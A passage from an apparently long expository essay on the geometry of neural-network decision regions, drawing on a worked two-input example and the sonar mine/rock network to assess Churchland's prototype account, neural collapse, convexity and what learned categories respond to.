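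A search that follows the slope can miss the boundary if its steps are too long. Extrapolating from the slope of D at (0.2, 0.2) puts the crossing near (0.88, 0.88). A single jump to that point would pass over the whole mine band and land in the other rock triangle. At (0.5, 0.5), the two sigmoid steps have equal and opposite slopes, so the gradient is exactly zero and gives no direction. Similar failures occur in real networks. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* reports that in networks trained past their best test performance, gradients far from the boundary were often zero in practice. Even a successful search gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, because it may have missed a nearer crossing.

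**Taking a flat slice.** A slice is a plane through the input space, and classifying a grid of points on it produces a map. The map is accurate, including its distances, but it leaves out everything off the plane. A one-dimensional slice of the worked example can also miss a region. With x₂ held at 0, s runs only from 0 to 1, so the network seems to have a single threshold at x₁ = 0.6, and the second rock triangle does not appear. With x₂ held at 0.5, both triangles appear.

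A projection flattens the whole space onto a few dimensions. If only x₁ is kept, one rock triangle covers 0 to 0.6 and the other covers 0.4 to 1, so their projections overlap even though the triangles are 0.57 apart in the square. The projection of the mine band covers the entire range. The picture therefore wrongly suggests that rock is in one piece and that the categories overlap everywhere.

Labbaf and colleagues observed this effect with a 13-input network that estimates heart attack risk. With one setting, their method found regions that filled every two-dimensional projection they plotted, although none of the regions filled the input space. They still consider projections more informative than simple slices, because a projection includes some trace of the whole region. A slice is safer for judging whether pieces are connected or how far apart they are, because although it can omit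 a piece, it cannot make two separate points look like one.

Labbaf and colleagues start from one input that the network classifies as a mine, and they write two statements. The first is that the input has exactly these values. The second is that the input is valid, the network computes its answer according to its weights, and the answer is not "mine". These statements contradict each other because the network does classify this input as a mine. A logic program then searches for a Craig interpolant, which is a weaker statement that follows from the first and still contradicts the second. The interpolant defines a region around the original input, and the network is certain to classify every valid input in that region as a mine.

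Interpolants can describe relations between inputs, such as "x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.3". Older methods with similar guarantees give each input its own interval, so the region they describe is a box. The largest box that fits inside the mine band covers 16% of the square, which is a quarter of the band.

The guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside the region, which may belong to the same category. For example, a certified region around (0.2, 0.2) need not include the other rock triangle. With one setting, the region contained only the original point. Computation time also rises with network size. Computing a region took about 0.04 seconds for the heart attack network and about 10 seconds for a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 200 hidden units, but attempts to reduce the digit classifier's formulas to their simplest form exceeded the two-hour limit. The program works with linear arithmetic,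 so a sigmoid network would first need a piecewise-linear approximation.

### Distance, curvature and volume in image classifiers

The most detailed measurements of boundaries come from image classifiers. Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so the inputs lie in a cube whose longest diagonal is about 55.

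Paiton and colleagues measured how close the boundary lies to such photographs. They tested an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version of each of two network designs, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70. For each of 100 correctly classified test images, they searched for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and continued until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. They also tried 100 random directions within the space spanned by these 50, locating the boundary along each by repeated halving.

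The table gives the percentage accuracy after a step of fixed length in the closest direction found and in the tenth.

| Step length | Ordinary training, closest direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, closest direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| 0.1 | 51.4 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 90.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 79.9 | 90.8 |
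| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.3 | 73.6 |

After ordinary training, a step of 0.25 changes the network's answer for nearly every image, though it is less than half a percent of the cube's diagonal. The boundary is not much farther away in the tenth direction than in the closest. For the ordinarily trained network, the changes were not visually noticeable in any of the 50 directions. In the random directions, the distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as the number of dimensions increased, which is evidence against the idea that nearby crossings come from a few narrow spikes in the boundary.

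These distances are again upper limits, and 50 directions are a small part of 3,072. Paiton and colleagues also left out random directions where the crossing lay outside the valid pixel range. That removed up to 60% of the directions for the ordinarily trained network, so the average over all random directions would probably be larger.

Curvature measures how sharply the boundary bends. In *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) found that the boundary near photographs is flat in most directions. In the earlier version, *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, they measured the boundary's curvature near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for each of two older networks. The few strongly curved directions were largely the same from image to image. They collected 200 of these shared directions and measured what share of the length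 of a change to an image lay within them. For one network, the share was 0.64 for changes designed to fool it, 0.25 for random changes and 0.10 for the difference between two photographs. Moving from one photograph to another therefore mostly avoids the strongly curved directions.

Paiton and colleagues repeated the curvature measurement with a corrected formula. A ReLU boundary has creases instead of smooth bends, so they trained networks with a smooth substitute for the ReLU. At every boundary point they examined, the surface curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. The distance to the boundary and its curvature depended much more on the training method than on the network's design or test accuracy.

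In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Matthew Burfitt, Jacek Brodzki and Paweł Dłotko estimated how much boundary there is in a given part of the input space. They drew 100,000 random points and counted how many lay within a small distance ε of the boundary. The layer within that distance has a volume of about 2ε times the boundary's surface area. In the worked example, the two boundary lines have a total length of 1.70, so with ε = 0.01 about 3.4% of random points should fall in the layer.

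They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on two collections of small grey images, MNIST and Fashion MNIST, with ten random starts for each setting. They varied dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units during training, from 0 to 50%. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, the boundary volume around the training images reached a minimum at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. But the volume around boundary points between the categories generally rose with dropout. Fully connected networks like the sonar network showed no consistent pattern. On MNIST, the volume between categories fell with dropout under one training method and rose under another.

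The abstract's claim that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy in convolutional networks is stronger than these results support. Smaller boundary volume was associated with higher accuracy only near the training images. The counts also depend on a fast gradient search that can miss nearby crossings, so a measured volume may be too small. A difference in measured volume between two networks could partly reflect how easily the search follows their gradients.

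### Whether a region is in one piece

The rock region in the worked example is in two separate pieces. The argument for a partition is consistent with such splits in larger networks too, but tests of image classifiers have found connected regions.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* describes a search for a path between two inputs that a network puts in the same category, without leaving that category. If the straight line between them leaves it, the search moves the line's midpoint to a nearby point inside the category, then repeats the process on each half. The researchers applied it to CaffeNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. They tried 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two photographs with the same answer, a photograph and a picture of something else altered to get the same answer, and a photograph and random noise altered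 in the same way. The search found a path for every pair, and the path was usually almost straight.

A mixture of inputs from one region could fall outside it, so the regions were not convex. A random mixture of two photographs with the same answer kept that answer about 80% of the time, but a mixture of five or more usually did not.

A region in one piece can still have a hole, as a ring does. A region is simply connected if it is in one piece and any closed loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving it. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested for holes in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*. They took four images that the network gave the same answer, joined them into a loop with the earlier path search, and tried to stretch a surface across the loop. Where a patch of the surface contained a different answer, they divided it into four and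 moved any corners outside the region back into it. They accepted a patch if every point on a grid across it had the same answer as the original images, or if its four corners had that answer and differed by no more than about half a grey level per pixel.

They filled all 6,000 loops tested in six ImageNet classifiers, 1,000 in each. Most loops needed many patches, with the average per loop ranging from about 4,500 in one classifier to about 24,000 in another. They also filled all 2,000 loops in two trained networks for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories. In untrained networks with random weights, they filled only 877 of 1,520 loops. The other 643 reached the limit on subdivision, which does not prove that those regions have holes. The comparison is also imperfect because an untrained network put all 10,000 test images in the same category, and the researchers had to adjust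 its scores to get several categories.

They tested the method on an artificial region with a known hole. When the hole's radius was half a grey level or more, the method correctly failed to fill a loop around it. When the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less, the method filled the loop and missed the hole. They also rechecked two of the accepted surfaces at 8,450 points and found six wrong answers, all inside patches that had been accepted because they were small. The evidence therefore suggests that the regions have no large holes near the tested images, but very small holes remain possible. Some of the constructed inputs may also have pixel values outside the valid range, so a surface that fills a loop might include points that are not possible images.

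These results are compatible with the two rock triangles because the worked example was built by hand to have a divided category, while the image classifiers learned their categories from photographs. The image tests also sample a limited set of inputs. Finding a path for all 1,000 pairs of one kind still allows a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, and the tests could miss a small isolated piece that contains no photographs.

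Pieces of a category that look separate in a slice can also be connected through other dimensions. Suppose the worked example gains a third input, x₃, between 0 and 1, and a third hidden unit, h₃ = σ(20(x₃ − 0.5)), and the mine output becomes σ(10(h₁ − h₂ − h₃) − 5). On the slice x₃ = 0, the band and the two triangles look the same as before. At x₃ = 1, h₃ is close to 1 and every input is classified as rock. A path can now go from (0.2, 0.2, 0) up to (0.2, 0.2, 1), across to (0.9, 0.9, 1) and down to (0.9, 0.9, 0) without leaving the rock region. An extra input does not always create such a path. If the mine output did not depend on x₃, the band would extend through the whole cube and keep the two rock pieces separate.

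None of these studies tested a sonar network. A flat surface can separate all 208 echoes, so a network can classify them correctly without splitting either category into pieces, but a particular trained network could still split one. A simple check would be to run the path search between pairs of rock echoes. If the search finds a path along which the network classifies every point as rock, the two echoes lie in the same piece. If it finds none, they may still be connected, unless the weights show that no path exists, as in the two-input example.

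## Reading the categories in the hidden layer

The sonar network's boundary is always flat in the activation space of its hidden layer, although in the input space it can bend and a category can be in several pieces. The difference D is a weighted sum of the hidden units' responses plus a constant, so the points where D = 0 form a straight line if there are two hidden units, a plane if there are three, and a flat surface of 11 dimensions if there are 12. All the bending happens between the inputs and the hidden layer, where the sigmoids stretch some parts of the input space and squeeze others.

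### Churchland's subvolumes and prototypes

Churchland looked for the network's categories in activation space. In a later textbook chapter, *Neuroscience*, he describes the seven-dimensional space of his smaller network. Training gradually adjusts the weights until mine echoes fall in one large subvolume of this space and rock echoes in another, with no overlap. Points near the center of a subvolume represent prototypical examples of the category and produce a clear answer. Points near the surface between the subvolumes produce a less decisive answer, such as 0.4 for mine and 0.7 for rock.

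The lack of overlap follows from the network's success at labeling the training echoes. The output units receive only the hidden responses and can divide activation space only with a flat surface. If the network labels every training echo correctly, the mine and rock points must lie on opposite sides of that surface.

In the real study, the network with 12 hidden units made almost no errors on its training echoes but misclassified 10 to 15% of new ones. Churchland understates this difference when he writes that accuracy on new samples is only negligibly lower than on the training samples.

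A well-known drawing of the account also needs a correction. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019) adapted it from Churchland in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*. It shows an irregular surface dividing a three-dimensional space, with a sphere on each side marking a prototype, which they define as the center point or subvolume of its part of the partition. The surface should be flat when a hidden layer feeds directly into the outputs, as in the sonar network. An irregular surface would fit the input space, or an early layer of a deeper network.

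### The worked example in activation space

The two-input network has two hidden units, so its activation space is a square. Both hidden units depend only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂, so inputs with the same sum produce the same point. As s rises from 0 to 2, this point moves along the bottom edge of the square from (0, 0) almost to (1, 0), then up the right edge to (1, 1). All inputs fall on this bent curve, and the rest of the square is empty.

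Most mine inputs land near (1, 0), and most rock inputs land near (0, 0) or (1, 1). The network's boundary is the line h₁ − h₂ = 0.5, which cuts off the corner at (1, 0). One line is enough in the hidden layer, although no single line could separate the mine band from both rock triangles in the input square.

The natural prototype for "mine" is (1, 0). Averaging the two rock corners gives (0.5, 0.5) as the prototype for "rock", but no input produces this point. The first hidden unit's response is 0.5 only when s = 0.6, where the second unit's response is practically zero.

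Even so, choosing the nearer prototype gives exactly the network's boundary. A point is equally far from both prototypes when

(h₁ − 1)² + h₂² = (h₁ − 0.5)² + (h₂ − 0.5)²

The squares of h₁ and h₂ cancel, which leaves h₁ − h₂ = 0.5. The corners approximate the true averages, which are about (0.96, 0.04) for mine and (0.55, 0.45) for rock when inputs are spread evenly over the input square. Using these averages in the rule moves the lower boundary from s = 0.600 to s = 0.603.

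The table compares each point's distance from its own category's prototype with its distance from the boundary.

| Input | Hidden responses | Category | Distance from own prototype | Distance from boundary | Mine output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1.00, 0.00) | mine | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.993 |
| (0.35, 0.35) | (0.88, 0.00) | mine | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.978 |
| (0.29, 0.29) | (0.40, 0.00) | rock | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.272 |
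| (0.2, 0.2) | (0.02, 0.00) | rock | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.008 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.00, 1.00) | rock | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.007 |

Churchland's description fits the mines well, since the output is clearest for inputs close to the mine prototype. But it is backwards for the rocks, because the rock inputs closest to the rock prototype are the ones the network almost classifies as mines, and the inputs it most clearly classifies as rocks are the farthest from that prototype.

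Points of one category can also be farther apart than points of different categories. The hidden responses to the rock inputs (0.2, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.9) are 1.40 apart, while those to (0.2, 0.2) and the mine input (0.5, 0.5) are 0.98 apart. Churchland holds that in a trained network similar things in the world produce nearby points in activation space and dissimilar things produce distant ones, but correct classification alone does not guarantee this.

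Outputs near a tie are rare in the example. The mine output lies between 0.4 and 0.6 only when s is within about 0.008 of a boundary, which covers about 2% of the input square.

### Prototypes and flat boundaries

The cancellation in the example happens for any two prototypes in any number of dimensions. Let p be the mine prototype, q the rock prototype, and h the hidden responses to some input. The point h is closer to p when

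|h − p|² < |h − q|²

Expanding both sides gives |h|² − 2h·p + |p|² and |h|² − 2h·q + |q|², where h·p is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. The term |h|² appears on both sides and drops out, leaving

2h·(p − q) > |p|² − |q|²

The left side is a weighted sum of the hidden responses and the right side is a constant, so the boundary is flat. It crosses the midpoint of the line from p to q at a right angle.

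Any flat boundary between two categories can also be described with prototypes, which weakens the case for them. We can pick almost any point on the mine side as p and take its mirror image across the boundary as q. Choosing the nearer of p and q then reproduces the network's answers exactly. Infinitely many pairs of prototypes therefore describe the same network. The weights of the output layer fix the boundary, but they do not single out a typical mine or a typical rock.

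The strength of the output doesn't single one out either. The mine unit's output keeps rising as h moves directly away from that unit's own flat surface on the mine side, even after h passes the middle of the mine echoes. Since each hidden response lies between 0 and 1, an output is strongest at a corner of activation space, where every hidden unit with a positive weight to that output is at 1 and every one with a negative weight is at 0. In the example, the mine output would be strongest at (1, 0), which some inputs nearly reach, and the rock output would be strongest at (0, 1), which no input comes close to.

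There is a case in which prototypes and sigmoids fit together. Suppose the two categories are equally common, and their hidden points form round clouds centered on p and q, with normally distributed distances and the same spread τ in every direction. The logarithm of the odds that h belongs to a mine is then

(|h − q|² − |h − p|²) / 2τ²

The squares cancel again, so the probability of "mine" is a sigmoid of the distance from the flat boundary. If L is the distance between the prototypes, the log-odds at the mine prototype are L² / 2τ². At a distance L past the mine prototype, directly away from the rock prototype, the log-odds are three times as high, although hardly any mines would land there. The output measures how much better "mine" fits than "rock", so an input can fit both categories badly and still get a confident answer.

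Churchland is right that training divides activation space into two parts and that points close to the dividing surface produce indecisive outputs. His claim that points near the center produce the clearest outputs is not true in general. It is approximately true when each category forms one compact cluster well away from the dividing surface, and checking this requires examining the hidden points themselves.

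### What the sonar network's hidden units detect

Gorman and Sejnowski called their 1988 study *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*. *Exploring the capacity of neural networks to recognize objects from dolphin echoes* (Wisniewski, DeLong and colleagues, 2013) reports that the early sonar networks found echo features similar to those human listeners said they used.

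This makes it less likely that the sonar network relied on an inaudible oddity in the recordings. But Wisniewski and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm a cue that listeners report without analyzing the sounds, and that some cues may be hard to put into words, such as a combination of frequency and loudness that changes over time. They also think such networks almost certainly do not reproduce how humans or dolphins perceive echoes. Even a feature that both the listeners and the network used could be peculiar to this one cylinder and this one rock.

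Their own experiment shows in more detail how to examine hidden units in a sonar network. It used echoes from a wooden, a copper and a ceramic object, which human listeners had already learned to identify. Each recording was a train of 18 echoes. The researchers measured the amplitude and peak frequency of each echo, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of both, which gave 40 numbers for each train.

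They first gave these numbers to a self-organizing map, a network that receives no labels. The map had nine units, and each unit's weights described one typical input. For each train, the learning rule found the unit with the most similar weights and moved the weights of that unit and its neighbors toward the input. The map is literally a prototype system, because each train goes to the unit whose stored example it most resembles.

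One unit responded only to trains from the wooden object and another only to trains from the ceramic one. Units on opposite sides of the map responded only to copper, and their weights contained the lowest and the highest mean frequencies. Averaging the two into a single copper prototype would give a middle frequency that describes neither group. This is the same difficulty as with the two rock triangles, but in real echoes. The three units in the top row each responded to more than one object, so similarity alone did not fully separate the categories.

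The researchers then trained 20 networks by backpropagation, each with 40 inputs, 30 hidden units and three outputs. They used only echoes from the front of each object for training. By the last block of training, the networks identified each object correctly at least 80% of the time, and they also scored above the chance level of 33% on echoes from four new angles.

Wisniewski and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the weights leaving each input to find out what the hidden units responded to. The hidden units depended on both frequency and amplitude, and neither dominated. The listeners had mostly reported frequency and timbre, and several had also mentioned amplitude for the unfamiliar angles.

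Average weights are a rough guide to how much each input matters. A large weight has little effect if its input hardly varies, or if the hidden unit it leads to has little influence on the outputs. The average also doesn't show how the network combines its inputs. In the two-input example, all four weights into the hidden layer are 20. Their equal size correctly shows that both inputs matter equally, but not that middling sums are mines and extreme sums are rocks, which depends on the biases and on the opposite signs of the weights to the output. The researchers therefore also picked one representative network and examined the hidden units with the strongest positive and negative weights to each output.

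### How learning categories changes distances

If training builds compact clusters, the distances between hidden points should change as a network learns its categories. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991), in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, measured these distances before and after category learning. They wanted to explain categorical perception, in which people perceive a difference of the same size as smaller within a category than across its boundary. Two shades of yellow, for example, look more alike than a yellow and a green whose wavelengths differ by the same amount.

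Their networks learned to sort eight "lines" into short (lengths 1 to 4) and long (5 to 8). Each line was a list of eight numbers. In the place code, only the number in the position matching the line's length was 1, so a line of length 4 was 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0. In the thermometer code, all the numbers up to that position were 1, so the same line was 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0. The place code makes every pair of lines equally far apart. With the thermometer code, the distance between two lines is the square root of the difference in their lengths, so lines of lengths 4 and 5 are 1 apart and lines of lengths 1 and 4 are 1.73 apart. Each code also had a blurred version, in which some activity spread to neighboring inputs, and a version that suppressed the neighbors, making six codes in all.

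Each network first learned to reproduce its input, which required the hidden layer to distinguish all eight lines but not to classify them as short or long. The researchers recorded the distance between the hidden responses to every pair of lines. They then added an output for the category, continued training on both tasks, and measured the distances again. For each code, they trained 50 networks on the first task and used each as the starting point for ten category networks, making 3,000 category networks in total.

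With all six codes, lines in the same category moved closer together, lines in different categories moved farther apart, or both. This still happened with 12 hidden units, more than the number of inputs, which suggests the cause was not a small hidden layer having to compress the inputs. The effect was smaller but still present when training stopped as soon as the network could tell the categories apart.

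Continuing from the same weights might have produced part of the change, so the researchers also compared networks trained only to reproduce the lines with separate networks trained on both tasks from the start. The effect was much weaker in this comparison and did not appear with every code. Part of the change in the main experiment therefore came from the order of training.

Distances change near the boundary because backpropagation pushes hidden points there harder than points well inside their category. For a mine with output y, the push is proportional to (1 − y) · y(1 − y) and acts at right angles to the output unit's flat surface. This factor is 0.125 at the boundary, where y = 0.5, and falls to 0.009 when y = 0.9 and 0.0001 when y = 0.99. Harnad and colleagues likewise describe a force that shrinks exponentially with distance from the boundary.

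This push moves points away from the boundary, not toward a prototype. Clusters form because hidden responses must stay between 0 and 1, so points that move outward pile up at the edges and corners of activation space. In the sonar network, the push stopped even sooner because the training procedure ignored errors below 0.2.

The corners also help explain why some networks had trouble learning the categories. With three hidden units, activation space is a cube with eight corners, and with the plain place code the eight lines moved toward the corners while the network was learning to reproduce them. There are 70 ways to choose four corners for the short lines, but a plane can separate those four from the others in only 14 cases: the six faces of the cube, and the eight sets made up of a corner and its three neighbors. If each line moved to a corner at random, four networks in five would have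 to rearrange their hidden points before they could learn the categories. The networks with this code, and especially those with the place code that suppressed neighbors, failed most often.

In *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets* (1995), Harnad, Hanson and Lubin repeated their experiment with 12 lines and three categories. The changes in distance were again similar for all six codes and were largest near the category boundaries. They also taught some networks the categories of only the two end lines in each group, then tested them on the two middle lines. The network with the place code got the middle lines wrong, while one with a blurred thermometer code got them right.

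Most of this difference arises because backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the activity of the sending unit. With the place code, the input for line 2 is zero whenever the network trains on line 1 or line 4, so the weights from that input do not change. With the thermometer code, neighboring lines share most of their active inputs, so training on one line also changes the network's response to the others. The sonar inputs are more like the thermometer code because echoes from nearby angles have similar numbers. A new echo can therefore fall near the training echoes in activation space.

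*Warping Similarity Space in Category Learning by BackProp Nets* proposes that categories can change distances in two ways. Hidden points can move to the correct side of the boundary, and the network can give less weight to some features. Both happen in the two-input example. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) are at opposite corners of the input square, 1.41 apart, but they produce the same hidden point because they have the same sum. The network discards the difference x₁ − x₂ because its categories do not depend on it.

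### Neural collapse

The clustering can become extreme in modern image classifiers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training networks after they stopped making errors on their training images. They trained three network designs on seven standard image collections, each with the same number of training images in every category.

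They found that the last hidden layer approached a simple arrangement, which they named neural collapse. The points of each category drew together around their average. The averages moved to equal distances from the overall center and from one another, as far apart in direction as possible. With C categories, the cosine of the angle between any two averages is then −1/(C − 1), so the angle is 180 degrees for two categories, 120 degrees for three and about 96 degrees for ten. The output weights for each category came to point in the same direction as its average, and the network's answer became the category with the nearest average.

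A collapsed network comes close to Churchland's description. It has one prototype per category, real inputs produce points close to their category's prototype, and the nearest prototype determines the answer. Infinitely many sets of prototypes would give the same boundary, but the training examples determine a single set, so the prototypes are no longer arbitrary.

The two-input network could never reach this state, however long it trained and however many units its hidden layer had. Along a straight line through the input space, a sigmoid unit's response only rises, only falls, or stays the same. Its response to the mine (0.5, 0.5) must therefore lie between its responses to the rocks (0.2, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.9). If every hidden unit responded identically to the two rocks, each would respond the same way to the mine, and the network could not tell the mine from the rocks. A second hidden layer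 removes this obstacle, because one of its units can combine h₁ and h₂ to give a response near 0 for both rock triangles and near 1 for the band between them.

The same argument does not rule out collapse in the sonar network, even though it has only one hidden layer. A flat surface can separate all 208 echoes, so no mine echo lies on a straight line between two rock echoes. But training ignored small errors and ran for only 300 passes, so there is little reason to expect the hidden points to have collapsed.

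Neural collapse describes training examples, and a new image can still land between the category averages or near the wrong one. Tight clusters also don't show that a category is natural, because training pulls examples together according to their labels. A network flexible enough to memorize randomly assigned labels could in principle gather those arbitrary groups into tight clusters too.

### Whether the regions are convex

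A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts correspond to convex regions of a space of qualities such as hue and brightness. Assigning each point to its nearest prototype always produces convex regions, so convexity is a natural test of a prototype account. It is a weaker requirement than tight clustering.

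In the last hidden layer, a network passes this test automatically. Suppose category k has a larger weighted sum than category j at two points. The difference between the two sums changes at a constant rate along the line between the points, and since it is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere between them. The same is true for every other category, so the region of category k is convex. This holds even for random weights, so it is not evidence of learning.

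The two-input example also passes, although its rock region is in two pieces in the input space. In activation space, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the rock side, but no input produces any point on it except very close to its ends. The rock region in activation space is therefore convex only because it includes hidden responses that never occur.

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2025) used two tests of convexity that can be informative in earlier layers, where nothing guarantees it. In one, they chose points on the straight line between the activations of two examples of the same category and checked whether the rest of the network assigned those points to that category. In the other, they linked each example's activations to those of its nearest neighbors, followed the shortest path through these links between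 two examples of the same category, and counted how many of the examples along the way belonged to that category.

The two tests can disagree. In the hidden layer of the two-input example, the rock region would be perfectly convex by the straight-line test. The neighbor test uses only points that real inputs produce, so a path from a rock near (0, 0) to one near (1, 1) would have to follow the bent curve through the mines at (1, 0). This test would therefore show that mines separate the rocks, which the straight-line test would miss.

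The researchers applied these tests to networks for images, text, audio, human movement and medical data, and found approximately convex regions in all of them. In the input space of image classifiers, by contrast, a mixture of several photographs from one category usually falls outside that category's region. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, generally made the regions more convex. Categories with more convex regions before fine-tuning tended to be classified more accurately after it. Convexity may not be the cause, since a network whose earlier training already groups the relevant examples together would probably have more convex regions and also be easier to fine-tune.

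## Testing what a category responds to

A category's region can be convex and in one piece without matching the name that people give it. The sonar network's first category is labeled "mine", but the network trained on echoes from one metal cylinder and one roughly cylindrical rock. High accuracy on those echoes has at least four possible explanations. The network might respond to something that mines have in common, to metal, to this particular cylinder, or to a feature of the recordings that happened to differ between the two objects. All four would lead to much the same answers for the echoes in the data set, so testing the network on more echoes from the same two objects, recorded in the same way, cannot show which explanation is correct.

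Echoes from other objects can distinguish between the readings. The table shows the answer each reading predicts, assuming the experimenter records the first three echoes under exactly the conditions used for the original rock.

| New echo | "Mine" | "Metal object" | "This cylinder" | "Feature of the recordings" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mine with a plastic case | mine | rock | rock | rock |
| A steel anchor | rock | mine | rock | rock |
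| The original cylinder | mine | mine | mine | rock |
| The original rock, recorded as the cylinder was | rock | rock | rock | mine |

Any two readings differ in at least one row. An experimenter would need many echoes from several mines and several anchors, because the network mislabels 10 to 15% of new echoes even from the two objects it was trained on, and its output may change with the aspect angle.

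A fifth reading, "cylindrical object", is unlikely because the rock Gorman and Sejnowski chose was also roughly cylindrical. The network might instead be responding to a feature of the recordings, which is harder to rule out. According to ibiblio, the rock echoes were recorded under "similar conditions" to the cylinder echoes, but those conditions could still have differed in some way the network detects.

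### Sonar experiments that varied the object

Au, Shizumura and colleagues (1996), in *Aspect-independent sonar recognition of cylinders using dolphin-like signals*, removed size and outer shape as cues by using four cylinders that were each 10.2 cm long and 3.8 cm across. One was stainless steel filled with water, one was aluminum filled with water, one was aluminum filled with foam, and one was coral rock pebbles set in epoxy. The three metal cylinders had equally thick walls. The researchers sent dolphin-like pulses at each cylinder from every degree between broadside and end-on, and recorded 50 echoes at each angle, about 18,000 in total. Two networks analyzed the frequencies and the outline of each echo, and a third combined their results.

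The system identified more than 90% of echoes correctly when it had trained on angles 4 degrees apart, and about 80% when they were 10 degrees apart. It could therefore tell apart two aluminum cylinders that differed only in their filling. An echo evidently contains enough information to identify one metal cylinder among others of the same size. A network trained on a single metal object could use that information, so the sonar network's category could realistically be "this cylinder".

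Even smaller differences can affect an echo. In *The ability to recognize objects from bottlenose dolphin (Tursiops truncatus) echoes*, DeLong, Heberle and colleagues (2013) describe experiments with hollow aluminum cylinders whose walls were 0.2 to 0.8 mm thicker or thinner than a standard of 6.35 mm. Dolphins and human listeners could both tell the standard from the others. In *Neural network modeling of a dolphin's sonar discrimination capabilities*, Andersen, Rasmussen and colleagues (1994) modeled this ability with a network that used the timing and frequencies of the echoes.

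DeLong and colleagues also describe two tests of what dolphins had learned. In a 1980 experiment, a dolphin learned to tell an upright foam cylinder from a foam cube with a flat face toward it. When the experimenters turned the cylinder so that its flat end also faced the dolphin, the dolphin was right only 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its category was apparently closer to "curved surface in front" than to "cylinder". In a 1991 experiment, a dolphin learned to tell apart cylinders of different materials, including aluminum and coral rock, at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees. It then scored 96 to 100% at four new angles. DeLong and colleagues suspect that the second task was easier because each new angle was within 15 degrees of a familiar one and the cylinders differed in material instead of shape.

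In one experiment, 26 people learned to identify a ceramic cross, a copper figure-eight and a wooden rectangle from slowed-down echoes of their front faces. They averaged 78% correct over a 60-degree range of angles, where guessing would give 33%. But each material came in only one shape, so we can't tell from the scores whether listeners recognized the material or the shape.

*Signal Feature Analysis Using Neural Networks & Psychoacoustics* (1993), a report to the US Office of Naval Research, avoided this problem by combining its factors in every possible way. The researchers made four hollow metal cylinders, one for each combination of brass or steel with a thick or thin wall. They recorded echoes from each cylinder at three angles, both while it lay on sand in a water tank and while it hung in the water. That gave 12 combinations of metal, wall thickness and angle in each setting, with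 16 echoes of each, half for training and half for testing. Ten Navy sonar technicians and several students listened to slowed-down versions of the echoes.

The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for the cylinders on sand. The networks received 23 numbers describing the frequencies in each echo.

| | Material | Wall thickness | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 33 |
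| Navy sonar technicians | 52 | 52 | 72 |
| Students | 57 | 52 | 64 |
| Networks without hidden units | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Networks with 2 hidden units | 79 | 89 | 100 |
| Networks with 4 hidden units | 100 | 100 | 100 |

To score 100% on material, a network had to put the thick and thin brass cylinders in the same category at all three angles. The brass category therefore can't stand for a single cylinder, but the score is only weak evidence that it stands for brass. The test echoes were further pings off the same four cylinders in the same positions, and the researchers kept whichever weights did best on those echoes. If repeated pings are nearly identical, the 96 training echoes amount to little more than 12 points, one for each combination of cylinder and angle. By Cover's formula, a flat boundary with 23 inputs can separate 12 points in general position however they are labeled. A network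 could probably have scored 100% just as easily if the researchers had picked six of the 12 combinations at random and labeled them "brass".

A harder test would be to train a network on the thin cylinders and then see whether it can identify the material of the thick ones. There is some reason to expect a lower score. The researchers also trained a different type of network, which received the frequencies in successive short time windows and added them up as it went. On the sand echoes, this network did only slightly better than chance on material and thickness but rather well on angle, much like the human listeners.

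*Signal Feature Analysis* also describes some features of a recording that could reveal the answer. A computer monitor two feet from the oscilloscope added electronic noise to the recordings of the hanging cylinders, and the researchers had to filter it out. If the echoes of different cylinders had started at different points in the recorded window, a network could have classified them by that difference. For the sand recordings, the researchers therefore lined up the echoes using the reflection from the back edge of the box that held the cylinder.

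They then added random noise to the test echoes to find out whether the networks relied on accidental details. When the noise had a standard deviation of 10% of the signal's maximum, most networks with either no hidden units or at least four still classified more than half the echoes correctly on all three properties. This makes it less likely that the networks relied on tiny quirks of individual pings. It doesn't rule out that they relied on a steady difference between recordings, such as a hum or a shift in timing, which could remain detectable despite the noise.

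### Shortcuts

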